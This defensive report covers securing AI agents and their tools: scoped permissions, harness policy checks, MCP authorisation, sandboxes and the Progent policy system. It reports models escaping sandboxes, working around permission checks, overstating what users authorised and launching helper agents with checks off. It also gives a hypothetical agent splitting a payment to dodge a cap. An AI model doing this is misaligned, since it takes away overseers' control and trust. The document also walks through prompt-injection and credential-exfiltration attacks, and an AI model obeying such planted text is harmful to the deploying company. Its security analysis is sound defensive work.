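# Securing a deployed frontier model and its tools: permissions, abuse monitoring, and protection against fine-tuning and distillation

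## What has to be protected, and from whom

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The developer, the company that trains the model, usually also runs it and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send text to the model and get text back. Deployers are organisations that use this access to build products or internal assistants. Many of those products are now agents. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own work and tool use in a loop of planning, acting, checking the result and adjusting until the task is done.

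A model on its own produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request to run code, read data or do something in another system, and ordinary software around the model carries out the request. Engineers call that software the harness. The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, keeps track of its work and produces effects outside itself. A deployer can put a check between the proposed action and its effect.

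### A company's accounts agent

A hypothetical manufacturer with a few hundred suppliers runs an accounts agent on a frontier model. The agent reads the mailbox where suppliers send invoices, opens the attachments, compares each invoice with the purchase order and pays the supplier through the bank's payment interface. When the figures disagree, it writes to the supplier or to a clerk in the finance team.

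When an invoice arrives by email, the harness passes the email's text to the model. The model requests the attachment, and the harness runs a PDF reader and returns the contents. The model then requests the purchase order. The amounts on the invoice and the purchase order match, so the model writes a tool call to pay $2,310 to supplier 4417. The harness forwards that call to the bank with a credential, a secret token that proves the request comes from the company, and the bank sends the money. At every step, the model's input contains a stranger's text alongside the company's own instructions.

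In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, nobody should let the accounts agent make payments unsupervised. Companies will be tempted to anyway, so this case is a fair test of the measures.

### What counts as a security boundary

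A security boundary is a line where a system checks every request, so that nobody has to trust what is outside it. Microsoft, in its criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to patch, describes it as a logical separation between domains with different levels of trust, such as the operating system's core and the programs users run. *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, quotes an older definition by Microsoft's Mark Russinovich, "a wall through which code and data can't pass" unless a security policy authorises it.

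Microsoft also lists features that make attacks harder but have limits by design, and by default it issues no security update when someone bypasses one. The list includes User Account Control, the Windows prompt that appears before a program changes the system. According to Shostack + Friends Blog, Microsoft gave up on making it a boundary before it shipped, because an internal security team had shown that it could not be defended. The feature was still useful because it moved applications away from running with full administrator rights. A model's refusals are similar in that they make misuse harder but can't be relied on as a security boundary.

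A permission check on the accounts agent could be a real boundary. O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes a similar case, in which planted text has completely fooled an agent into proposing to approve a $1.2 million invoice. A few lines of ordinary code compare the amount with a fixed limit of $50,000, discard the action before it reaches the bank, and notify a human. This requires the action to arrive in a structured form, with the vendor and the amount in separate fields. If the agent wrote "please approve the Acme invoice" in prose, another language model would have to interpret the sentence, which would reintroduce the uncertainty.

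The check gives the same result every time, but that result can be wrong. For example, a forged invoice for $49,000 would pass on every attempt.

### Why a refusal is not a boundary

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples and rewarding the replies they want. This training only changes the probabilities with which the model picks each next token (a word or piece of a word), and the model contains no code that blocks those requests.

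A language model also has no part that separates instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with databases. For years attackers typed database commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately, so that the database can never run the input as a command. This fix isn't available for a language model, because everything in its prompt is text from which it predicts the next token. Bhattarai and Vu (2026) similarly conclude in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that training alone cannot make the separation deterministic in AI systems for scientific work.

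The learned tendencies hold quite often, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted twin Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights. When asked for something harmful in a single message over the API, the model gave a harmless reply 94.67% of the time. On Anthropic's consumer site, where a standing set of instructions precedes every conversation, the figure was 99.53%. The grading was strict, and many of the failures were replies that discouraged the user but gave too much detail. Still, a page of instructions accounts for the difference between the two figures, so the tendencies are easier to shift than a hard barrier would be. As a coding agent, tested without the live product's extra safeguards, the model refused 90.3% of malicious requests.

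The record against planted instructions is better. Gray Swan, a security testing company, ran 1,804 attacks that had already worked on a range of models. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. Most of the successes came when the model was operating a screen with mouse and keyboard, and none came in the scenarios with structured tools. An accounts agent that clicked through the bank's website would therefore be more vulnerable than one that used a payment interface. Other developers' models did much worse on the same test, with most failing between 24% and 53% of the time at fifteen attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% of attacks hidden in processed content succeeded in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the successor,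 GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust.

These scores come from tests against known attacks, and they are weak evidence of how a model would hold up against an attacker who adapts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on one older model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time after a hundred attempts by an attacker who learned from each failure. It also describes an internal exercise in February 2026, in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine work. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude sent the employee's stored credentials to an outside address. The model had no reason to be suspicious because the instruction came from the legitimate user, and Anthropic concedes that a human contractor would have done the same. Only limits on which files the agent could open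 and which addresses it could reach would have stopped it.

Refusals are still useful. A spending limit doesn't check whether an invoice is genuine, but a model that notices an odd change of bank details may catch a fraudulent payment that the limit allows. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of frontier developers, adds that fixed controls alone may not strike the desired balance between security and usefulness. OpenAI and David C differ in emphasis. OpenAI calls the model's own alignment the primary lever against misaligned behaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer, while David C wants designers to put their effort into safeguards outside the model. For an agent that can pay people, David C's view seems safer to build on, since the loss from a single failure is large and the attacker chooses how often to try.

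### Who controls which part

No single party controls the whole system, so none can put all the protections in place. Many deployers also buy access through a cloud platform, a company that rents out computing and resells the developer's model, which adds another party.

| Part | What it is | Who controls it | In the accounts agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers that make up the model | Developer; a cloud platform that hosts the model also holds a copy | The company never sees them |
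| Interface | The channel for requests and answers | Developer or cloud platform | Carries the text of every email and invoice |
| Harness | The software that feeds the model and carries out its tool calls | Deployer, often with a kit from the developer or another supplier | The company's own program |
| Tools | The services the model can call | Deployer chooses them; outside firms run many of them | Mailbox, PDF reader, order database, payment interface |
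| Credentials | Keys and tokens that prove who is calling | Deployer issues and revokes them; users grant access to their own data | Mailbox login, bank token, API key |
| Customer accounts | The identities under which people buy access | Developer or cloud platform opens and closes them; the customer guards the login | The company's account with the developer |
| Logs | Records of requests, answers and actions | Developer or platform for the interface; deployer for the tools | Split between the developer and the company |

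The user, here the finance clerk, controls less than the other parties but still decides what to approve and which mailboxes to connect. In some products the developer also supplies the harness, which changes who controls what.

The developer and the deployer also know different things. The manufacturer knows which suppliers are real and the developer doesn't, but the developer can see that five hundred accounts are sending suspiciously similar requests, which no single deployer could notice. The deployer still has to get the other rows right because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool.

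### Four threats

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants text in material that a model reads, to make the model follow the outsider's instructions. The text can be in an email, a web page, a file or the output of a tool. The attacker needs no account, password or direct access to the system, because anyone can write to a place like the invoice mailbox. An attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that reads them.

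Security engineers have long called a program with this weakness a confused deputy. It has extensive rights, and someone with fewer rights tricks it into using them. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent, similar to the accounts agent, with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over one low-risk tool in its workflow, gains the agent's rights, alters contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alert because the logs attribute the actions to a trusted agent. The remedy starts with least privilege, the rule that a person or program should hold only the rights its task requires. Under this rule, the accounts agent could read one mailbox instead of the whole company's mail, and pay only suppliers already in the company's records.

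A customer who misuses the model already has a valid account and doesn't need to break in. A fraud investigator and a fraudster may ask the same question about forged invoices, and permissions can't be used to tell them apart. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes layers of protection for this problem: trained refusals, then classifiers (models that label a request or an answer as suspect or not), then offline detection and disruption of abusers. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more requests from users its systems have flagged as high-risk. These protections also affect honest customers. Anthropic says the classifiers on Fable 5.1 will keep blocking some benign requests because it has chosen a wide safety margin.

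Some customers can fine-tune the model as well as query it. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The manufacturer might use it to teach the model the company's account codes. Because the model learned to refuse requests through training, more training can weaken its refusals, whether or not the customer intends it.

A competitor who wants to copy the model could try to steal the weights. Developers can guard against that with ordinary security boundaries, and OpenAI mentions stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies. It is cheaper to buy the model's answers and use them for distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student acquires some of the teacher's abilities without access to its weights. Developers routinely do this to make smaller versions of their own models, but it becomes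 copying when the teacher belongs to someone else who has not agreed. Each request may look like ordinary business, so the evidence is in the pattern across requests. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes an Anthropic statement that lists distillation attempts with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry as areas where the company's safeguards intervene visibly.

An agent can exceed its task without an attacker. Suppose the finance team tells the accounts agent to clear the backlog by Friday, and it splits a $70,000 invoice into two payments to get under the limit. In real cases, Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach) to finish a job. Anthropic also reports that its internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 caught the model working around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what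 the user had authorised, and very occasionally starting helper agents with the checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, always in service of the user's task, but the figure covers only what the monitoring caught. A check is also not a boundary if the agent can switch it off, even if it rarely does.

| Threat | In the accounts agent | Measure meant to stop it | Fixed rule or estimate |
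|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider plants text | An email tells the agent to pay a new bank account | Scoped permissions (rights limited to named actions, resources and a period of time) and a sandbox; injection classifiers as a supplement | Mostly fixed rules |
| Customer misuses the model | Someone with a paid account asks for forged invoices | Refusals, classifiers, account monitoring, screening of fine-tuning | Estimate |
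| Competitor copies the model | A rival poses as an accounting firm and collects answers in bulk | Identity checks, usage limits, hiding the model's written reasoning, detection of bulk patterns | Mostly estimate |
| Agent exceeds its task | The agent splits a payment to get under the limit | Scoped permissions, a sandbox, human approval of large payments, monitoring of tool calls | Fixed rules for rights, estimate for monitoring |

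The last column depends on who can specify the permitted behaviour in advance. The manufacturer can list its suppliers and cap the daily total, and a daily cap per supplier would also have caught the split invoice. A developer with millions of customers cannot list the permitted questions. Where a fixed rule is possible, it also works whatever the cause. Anthropic notes that if credentials never enter the sandbox, they cannot be extracted from it by a careless user, an attacker or a model that has found a creative way to reach its goal.

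## Limiting what a model's tools may do

Ordinary software outside the model can refuse the accounts agent's payment of $2,310 at several points before it reaches supplier 4417. *The Agent Access Model*, a post by Silverlock on the blog of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a detailed design for these checks. The post gives no test results for the design, but it shows where a refusal can happen.

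### The path of one payment

The deployer's software sets the first limit before the model reads anything. When a task starts, for example because a new invoice has arrived, the software looks up a template for that kind of task. The template, which a person approved earlier, lists the tools and data the work needs. The software then removes any permission that whoever started the task doesn't hold. The agent cannot add to the remaining permissions while the task runs.

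The model proposes the payment as a tool call with separate fields for the supplier, the amount and the invoice number. The harness can reject the call if the tool is not in the template or a field is missing. In Silverlock's design, the software also freezes the complete request at this point, so that it sends exactly the request it checks. Otherwise a faulty component could change the recipient after the check.

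The harness then compares the request with the policy, a list of rules about tools and their arguments. For example, it checks that the supplier is on file and that the amount is below the cap. It blocks anything that no rule allows, and it can give the model the reason, so that the agent asks the clerk for help instead of retrying.

A permitted payment still needs a credential. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a task token tied to the running agent and to the person or system that started the work. The harness exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that works for only one resource and one action and is never shown to the model. The service that issues credentials can refuse if the task has ended, the request goes beyond the task, or security staff have suspended the agent.

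The bank runs its own checks on each request and can reject an expired credential, a credential meant for another service, or a payment above a limit the company has set with it. OpenAI advises deployers to put each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For a payment cap, that means the bank, because a cap in the harness cannot stop someone who steals the credential and calls the bank directly.

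The last step is a log, which lets the company find out later what happened but doesn't block any actions. OpenAI wants it to record who started the task, which agent acted, what it did and to which destination, who approved it, and what changed as a result. Silverlock adds that the software that enforces the rules must produce the log. Text that misleads a model can also distort the model's own account of its actions.

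If something goes wrong, responders have to stop the agent and revoke its credentials. Ending a task may leave a valid token in another service, and revoking a token doesn't stop work already under way.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems. The paper also recommends refusing access unless a rule grants it, and checking every access, not only the first. The policy check on the accounts agent follows both recommendations.

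Deployers now apply least privilege to agents in several ways. An allow-list lets the agent use only the tools, recipients or websites it names. Limits on arguments restrict what the agent may do with a permitted tool, such as how much it may pay. Many tools can start as read-only, since searching records is much less risky than changing them. This restriction needs upkeep, because a supplier's software update can add a write action to a read-only tool. OpenAI recommends keeping any new action switched off until its owner has reviewed it.

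An agent's access can also be limited in time. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes. It also recommends a separate cap on each agent's permissions, which holds even if someone later loosens the agent's ordinary policy.

Norm Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988, using a real incident at a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write usage statistics into a system directory that also held the billing file. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

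The accounts agent is in a similar position when a stranger's email names a bank account. One partial remedy is delegated identity, where the credential records both the agent and the person it is acting for. The order database can then check the clerk's rights as well as the agent's, and refuse to show the agent a contract that the clerk isn't allowed to see. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an existing standard, can carry this information in a token. According to Silverlock, another standard can tie the token to a secret key held by the harness, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

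Delegated identity doesn't solve prompt injection, however. If the clerk can pay suppliers, a fraudulent payment made in the clerk's name will pass the identity check. Delegated identity also works poorly when several people share one agent. If the finance director asks the agent about salaries and the clerk then asks for a summary of the conversation, the agent may reveal figures that the clerk isn't allowed to see. According to Silverlock, no widely deployed system is known to fully solve this. A company can give each person a separate agent, or limit the shared agent to what everyone may see, but both options make the agent less useful.

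### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits. The program that offers the tools is called an MCP server, and the agent's side of the connection is called an MCP client.

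Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the version released on 28 July, makes authorisation optional. Its rules cover servers reached over HTTP. A server that the client runs on the user's machine and talks to directly takes its credentials from that machine.

When a web-based server uses authorisation, it rejects the client's first request and should list the scopes, or named rights, that the client needs. The user approves these, and the client receives a token for that server alone. The server must reject tokens issued for any other service and must not pass the client's token to another service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that the other service might wrongly accept the token, and its logs might show the wrong caller.

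The same guidance describes a version of the confused deputy problem. Some MCP servers connect many clients to an outside service under one shared identity. If the outside service has stored the user's earlier consent, a hostile client may get access without asking the user. Such servers must therefore get the user's consent separately for each client.

Companies can also manage access to servers centrally through the system that already handles their staff logins, using an extension that the Model Context Protocol project now lists as stable. The manufacturer could use it to decide which employees' agents may connect to the payment server.

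MCP's authorisation rules don't cover individual tools or arguments, as Silverlock points out. A token that permits payments may work for $10 million as well as for $10. The deployer or the server operator has to write the rule that limits the amount.

### Reach and blast radius

OpenAI proposes two measures of an agent deployment to help decide which rules matter most. The reachable surface is the records and systems open to the agent, the actions it can take and the places it can send data. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with the controls in place. OpenAI also asks for the maximum completed effect, which is the worst outcome the agent can complete before someone or something else has to make a decision.

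An agent can have wide reach even if a person must approve its actions. For example, if an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies, a person might have to approve each reply before it is sent, but the agent has still read the sensitive records and might disclose them some other way.

For the accounts agent, a reasonable set of permissions might look like this.

| Tool | Allowed automatically | Allowed after the clerk approves | Never allowed |
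|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read the invoice mailbox | – | Read other mailboxes, delete mail |
| Outgoing email | Write to the finance team, or to the address on file for the supplier in question | Write to any other address | Send attachments |
| PDF reader | Open attachments from the invoice mailbox | – | Follow links inside them |
| Order database | Read purchase orders | – | Change them |
| Supplier records | Read names and bank details | – | Change bank details |
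| Payment interface | Pay a supplier up to $10,000 a day in total, to an account already on file | Pay more than that, or pay a new or recently changed account | Pay more than $50,000 at once or $150,000 a day in total |
| The policy itself | – | – | Read credentials, change rules |

To see the effect of the payment rules, suppose the company's bank account holds $4 million and the agent works every day. The daily limits reset at 9 a.m., and on weekdays the clerk checks the previous day's payments at the same time. The worst time for an attack is just after Friday's check, because three days' worth of payments can leave before the clerk checks again on Monday. The table assumes that an attacker has fooled the model completely.

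| Rules in force | Largest loss to an outsider with a new bank account | Largest loss to one dishonest supplier already on file |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Cap of $50,000 per payment | 80 × $50,000 = $4,000,000 | 80 × $50,000 = $4,000,000 |
| The same, plus a cap of $150,000 a day | 3 × $150,000 = $450,000 | 3 × $150,000 = $450,000 |
| The same, plus the approval rule | $0 without approval; $50,000 for each mistaken approval | 3 × $10,000 = $30,000 without approval |

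The cap on single payments doesn't reduce the largest possible loss, because a thief can still take the same total in 80 payments. The daily cap removes almost nine tenths of that loss, and the approval rule removes most of the rest. The ban on changing bank details also matters, because without it the agent could replace a supplier's account number and then pay the new account as if it were the existing one.

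These rules also slow some legitimate payments, because someone has to pay every invoice above $50,000 by hand, and on an unusually busy day the agent will stop when it reaches the daily cap. The calculation also counts only lost money. A fooled agent could still email one supplier the prices that another supplier charges.

### Policies written for each task

The accounts agent does one job, so a person can write its rules once. A general assistant may get a different job every few minutes, and a policy loose enough for all of them would block very little. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model instead writes a policy for each task, and ordinary code enforces it.

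A Progent rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions. For example, a rule might allow a payment only if it goes to supplier 4417 and is at most $2,310. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. When a call is blocked, the agent by default receives an explanation and can try another way to finish the task.

Limiting an agent's permissions is difficult because the agent often discovers which ones it needs only as it works. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. At first the agent needs only permission to find that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent messages to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent now needs permission to read more email and to post on Slack. One of those recent messages contains planted instructions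 to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which would require another permission. Both the legitimate request and the attack reach the agent as text returned by a tool.

Progent deals with this by treating wider and narrower policies differently. Write A(P) for the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. When the language model proposes a new policy P′, Progent checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

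which means that every call allowed under the new policy was already allowed under the old one. A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can all hold at once, searches for a call that P′ allows and P blocks. If there is no such call, the new policy is the same or narrower, and Progent adopts it automatically. If there is one, the new policy is an expansion and needs approval. In the example, limiting Slack messages to the user's own account is a narrowing, while adding the right to send email is an expansion. The agent's rights can therefore shrink by themselves but can grow only with approval, even if an attacker has fooled the model that writes the policies.

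Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB. AgentDojo simulates banking, Slack, travel booking and office work, and plants hostile instructions in tool results. It measures how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten scenarios and five attack templates, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

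The agent still did its legitimate tasks about as well, and other models lost little or no performance. A simpler defence, which chose the permitted tools for each task but ignored their arguments, was worse at both stopping attacks and preserving legitimate work. It could only block a tool entirely, which stopped legitimate work, or allow every use of it.

In the main tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the rule about expansions stopped nothing. The improvement came from the quality of the policies that the language model wrote, and mostly from the first one, written before the agent had read any untrusted text. That policy alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. This reviewer had fairly little to do, because only 6% of the proposed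 updates were expansions.

Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks from their tests. These attacks steered the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, and Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones are harder to fool even without such a system. On AgentDojo, attacks against Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. On current models, the gain in percentage points would probably be even smaller. The stronger reason to use such a system today is that its limits still apply when the model fails.

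*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), an outside assessment, is more cautious. It notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people easily get wrong when writing them by hand. It also warns that planted text might cause an update to loosen the limits. The approval rule for expansions protects against this only if the approver rejects the right requests.

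Silverlock's design is stricter on this point. Nobody can expand a task's rights while it is running, and work that needs more rights must restart as a separate, newly authorised task. This prevents mistaken approvals partway through a task, but it would also interrupt the agent in Progent's to-do list example, which has good reasons to ask for more rights. Silverlock accepts that broad restrictions will block some harmless work, especially at first.

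### Rights that accumulate

An agent that starts with few rights may accumulate more. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a client that needs a right it doesn't have is supposed to request a new token that covers the new right and every right it requested before, because it might otherwise lose one it still needs. As a result, an agent that reads orders in the morning and changes one at noon could still hold the right to change orders in the evening. If the server doesn't list the rights needed for the first request, the client requests every right the server advertises.

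Staff can cause the same problem. An agent fails with an access error, an engineer grants the missing permission, and nobody revokes it afterwards. AWS lists this among common mistakes and recommends quarterly reviews to find unused permissions. Short-lived credentials don't help, because each new credential carries whatever the policy allows, including permissions nobody needs any more.

Reviewers can compare the policy with the log, but they can misread the log. As Silverlock observes, a permission that the agent never uses may be there for a rare emergency. An action that the policy keeps blocking may look like ordinary work that needs a new permission, when it is really an attacker trying repeatedly. A person therefore still has to decide which permissions to add or remove.

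The theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in October 2026 shows how much a single deployment right can be worth. *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto* (Betz, 2026) puts the loss at $6.3 billion. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the company's investigation. In September, attackers posing as recruiters got an engineer to run malicious code on a work computer. On 20 October they used that computer to reach one of Binance's internal AI tools, and through it they compromised the machines of two more engineers. One of these machines held a token for deploying software. On 29 October the attackers used credentials stolen from the other to launch a program that started the theft, and the transfers took about four minutes.

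In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, argues that the hijacked AI tool was the only new element of the attack. The rest was familiar, including an overly broad deployment permission. Muncaster's account doesn't describe what the AI tool was allowed to do, so it is hard to tell whether tighter limits on the tool alone would have stopped the attack.

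Limits on the deployment token look more promising. If the attackers copied it on 20 October, a token that expired after an hour would have been useless nine days later. A token tied to a key on its owner's machine should have failed on a colleague's computer. These measures might not stop attackers who still control the owner's machine, since they could request a new token there. Requiring a second person to approve any change to the wallet system might have protected it better.

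Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026) reports that, according to co-CEO He Yi, the company had loosened some permissions while adopting AI that year. It now plans to limit employees to the information their jobs require. The looser permissions concerned staff access to sensitive information and may have been unrelated to the stolen token.

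### Approval by habit

The accounts agent's rules rely on the clerk's approval to prevent a $50,000 loss, which works only if the clerk reads the requests. Silverlock expects that people who see a stream of mostly harmless requests will soon click "approve" without reading. Silverlock's example is User Account Control in Windows, which asked for confirmation so often that users stopped paying attention.

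This argument rests on experience rather than a measured approval rate, which would be hard to interpret anyway. Suppose the accounts agent sends the clerk five payments a day, or about 1,250 in a working year, and perhaps one of them is fraudulent. A careful clerk would approve 99.9% of them, and a clerk who never looked would approve 100%. To tell the two apart, the company would have to occasionally insert fake requests and count how many the clerk catches.

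Progent's experiments give a rough idea of how much harm careless approval does. When the system accepted every expansion, 1.0% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, compared with none under a careful reviewer. Attacks aimed at the policy updates themselves, again with every expansion approved, raised the success rate only slightly. Careless approval did limited damage in this setting because the model that wrote the policies rarely proposed harmful expansions. But 1% is still a lot if the attacker can send thousands of emails. The careful reviewer was also an idealised one who would never agree to unrestricted payments.

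The most direct remedy is to ask people for approval less often. In Silverlock's design, the agent acts freely within its task, the software refuses everything outside it, and people decide only on task templates and a few high-risk actions. Requests should also be informative, and OpenAI wants reviewers to see the proposed effect, the resource it affects and the destination. A clerk can't judge a request like "Allow the agent to use the bank?" but would have a reason to phone the supplier if it read "Pay $38,000 to supplier 4417, whose bank account changed yesterday."

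### Harm from permitted actions

Even a carefully written policy can allow actions that are harmful only in combination. An agent allowed to read confidential data and send messages outside the company can leak that data. OpenAI therefore recommends testing combinations of tools as well as each tool separately.

A permitted action can also serve a purpose that nobody authorised. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The vendor and amount may be within the rules, but renewing means signing a contract, which the company never authorised the agent to do. A payment cap would not prevent this, but a rule that the agent may pay only against an existing purchase order probably would.

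Silverlock gives an example where the order of events matters. A finance agent compares a payment processor's report with two internal ledgers, and its template also allows it to open support cases with the processor. One ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent may both read the ledger and open the case, so a check that looks at each call separately would allow the leak.

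Silverlock makes the agent's rights depend on what it has already read. When the agent fetches the processor's confidential report, the software withdraws the agent's right to contact the processor before passing the report to the model. The agent can still post its result to the finance team, but only as a status and a few totals, because free text could contain an account history. When the planted instruction arrives, the harness refuses the support case, and the network separately blocks a direct connection to the processor. A compromised destination on the approved list could still leak data, and the protection depends on someone having already marked the report as confidential.

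## Containing an agent that reads hostile text or runs code

The attack in Silverlock's ledger example works only if the agent treats a sentence in a financial record as an instruction. Models can make this mistake because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text. Willison (2025), who named prompt injection, writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he knows of no reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of the text while treating another part only as data.

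The harness marks the source of each piece of text, and developers train models to prioritize the deployer's instructions over text that a tool returns. But the marks are just more tokens in the model's input, and acting on them is a learned tendency, like refusing harmful requests.

### Filtering and marking untrusted text

Some defences change the text before the model reads it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that delete suspected instructions, prompts that repeat the user's task after the untrusted text, and spotlighting, which marks or encodes that text to make its origin more obvious. All of these depend on a model behaving as it was trained to, so none is guaranteed to work.

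Filters can also stop an agent from completing harmless tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested the filter PIGuard on an agent that ran on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter reduced the success rate of the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark from under 10% to zero, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. When AutoDojo generated new attacks against the filtered agent, 8.2% of them worked. Adaptive testing, in which attackers revise their attempts after each failure, has lowered many claimed defence rates. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta* cites a study in which human testers got past all twelve defences they tried.

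### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An agent that obeys a planted instruction can't leak much if it has no access to private data or no way to send that data out. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to communicate with the outside. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email assistant that receives a stranger's message telling it to collect and forward sensitive mail. The theft fails if the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders, can't open the sensitive messages, or can send mail only to approved recipients.

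The accounts agent has all three abilities, because it reads suppliers' bank details, opens attachments from strangers and sends email. It can also make payments, and a fraudulent payment doesn't require any private data to leave the company. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, describes a broader test called the Agents Rule of Two. It allows an agent to do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change something outside itself. The accounts agent fails this test too, because its job requires all three. McKerchar expects the same of most agents that people want.

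The best-known thefts of this kind are still research demonstrations, but McKerchar cites an April 2026 Google study that found instructions planted on public web pages, ranging from pranks to attempts to steal data. Malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

### Files, networks, machines and secrets

If an attacker might fool the model, the deployer has to limit what the agent's programs can reach. This matters most for coding agents, which run software they have just written or downloaded. The accounts agent poses the same risk on a smaller scale because it opens files from strangers in a PDF reader, and a malicious file could take over the reader.

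As a first layer, the operating system can confine a program to named folders. The PDF reader could then open one attachment and save its text, but not look in the folder where an employee keeps login keys. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces this limit, and nothing the model writes can override it.

A network allow-list lets a program contact only approved addresses. The PDF reader needs no network access. An agent that researches suppliers online is harder to restrict, because someone has to approve each new address. McKerchar suggests that companies first only log an agent's traffic, then add alerts for large uploads and for connections to newly registered websites. Even opening a link can leak data, because the address can contain stolen text. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers therefore stop agents from automatically opening addresses that aren't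 already publicly indexed.

Containers and virtual machines separate the agent from the rest of the computer. A container gives a program its own view of files and network, but the program shares the kernel with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel can let it escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, which makes escape harder but uses more computing resources.

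Most agent harnesses offer a sandbox, but most leave it off by default, according to McKerchar (May 2026). In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user has to switch on the limits on files and network addresses. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can optionally run each session's tool calls in a separate container, but its documentation warns that this is "not a perfect security boundary". McKerchar recommends cloud versions such as Claude Code on the web and Codex web where possible, because they run on remote machines and provide stronger separation with less setup.

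Secrets such as passwords and bank tokens need separate protection. As in the payment path described earlier, a separate program can add the secret to the request so the model never sees it. But if the agent still writes the rest of the request, including the address, an attacker may be able to redirect it and collect the secret. A stricter arrangement, which McKerchar calls a sealed tool, lets the agent choose only the tool and a few parameters, while the separate program fixes the address and everything else. This means the agent can't improvise, and someone has to define every tool in advance. McKerchar found no single product that fully provides this, and recommends starting with the three to five most sensitive connections. For the accounts agent, the payment interface would come first.

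These layers don't stop an agent from misusing the tools it is allowed to use. An agent in a perfect sandbox could still pay the wrong supplier, so it also needs the scoped permissions described earlier. The agent's memory is another weak point. Planted text usually disappears when a conversation ends, but if the agent saves it to memory, it returns in every later session. McKerchar advises companies to log each change to an agent's memory as a security event.

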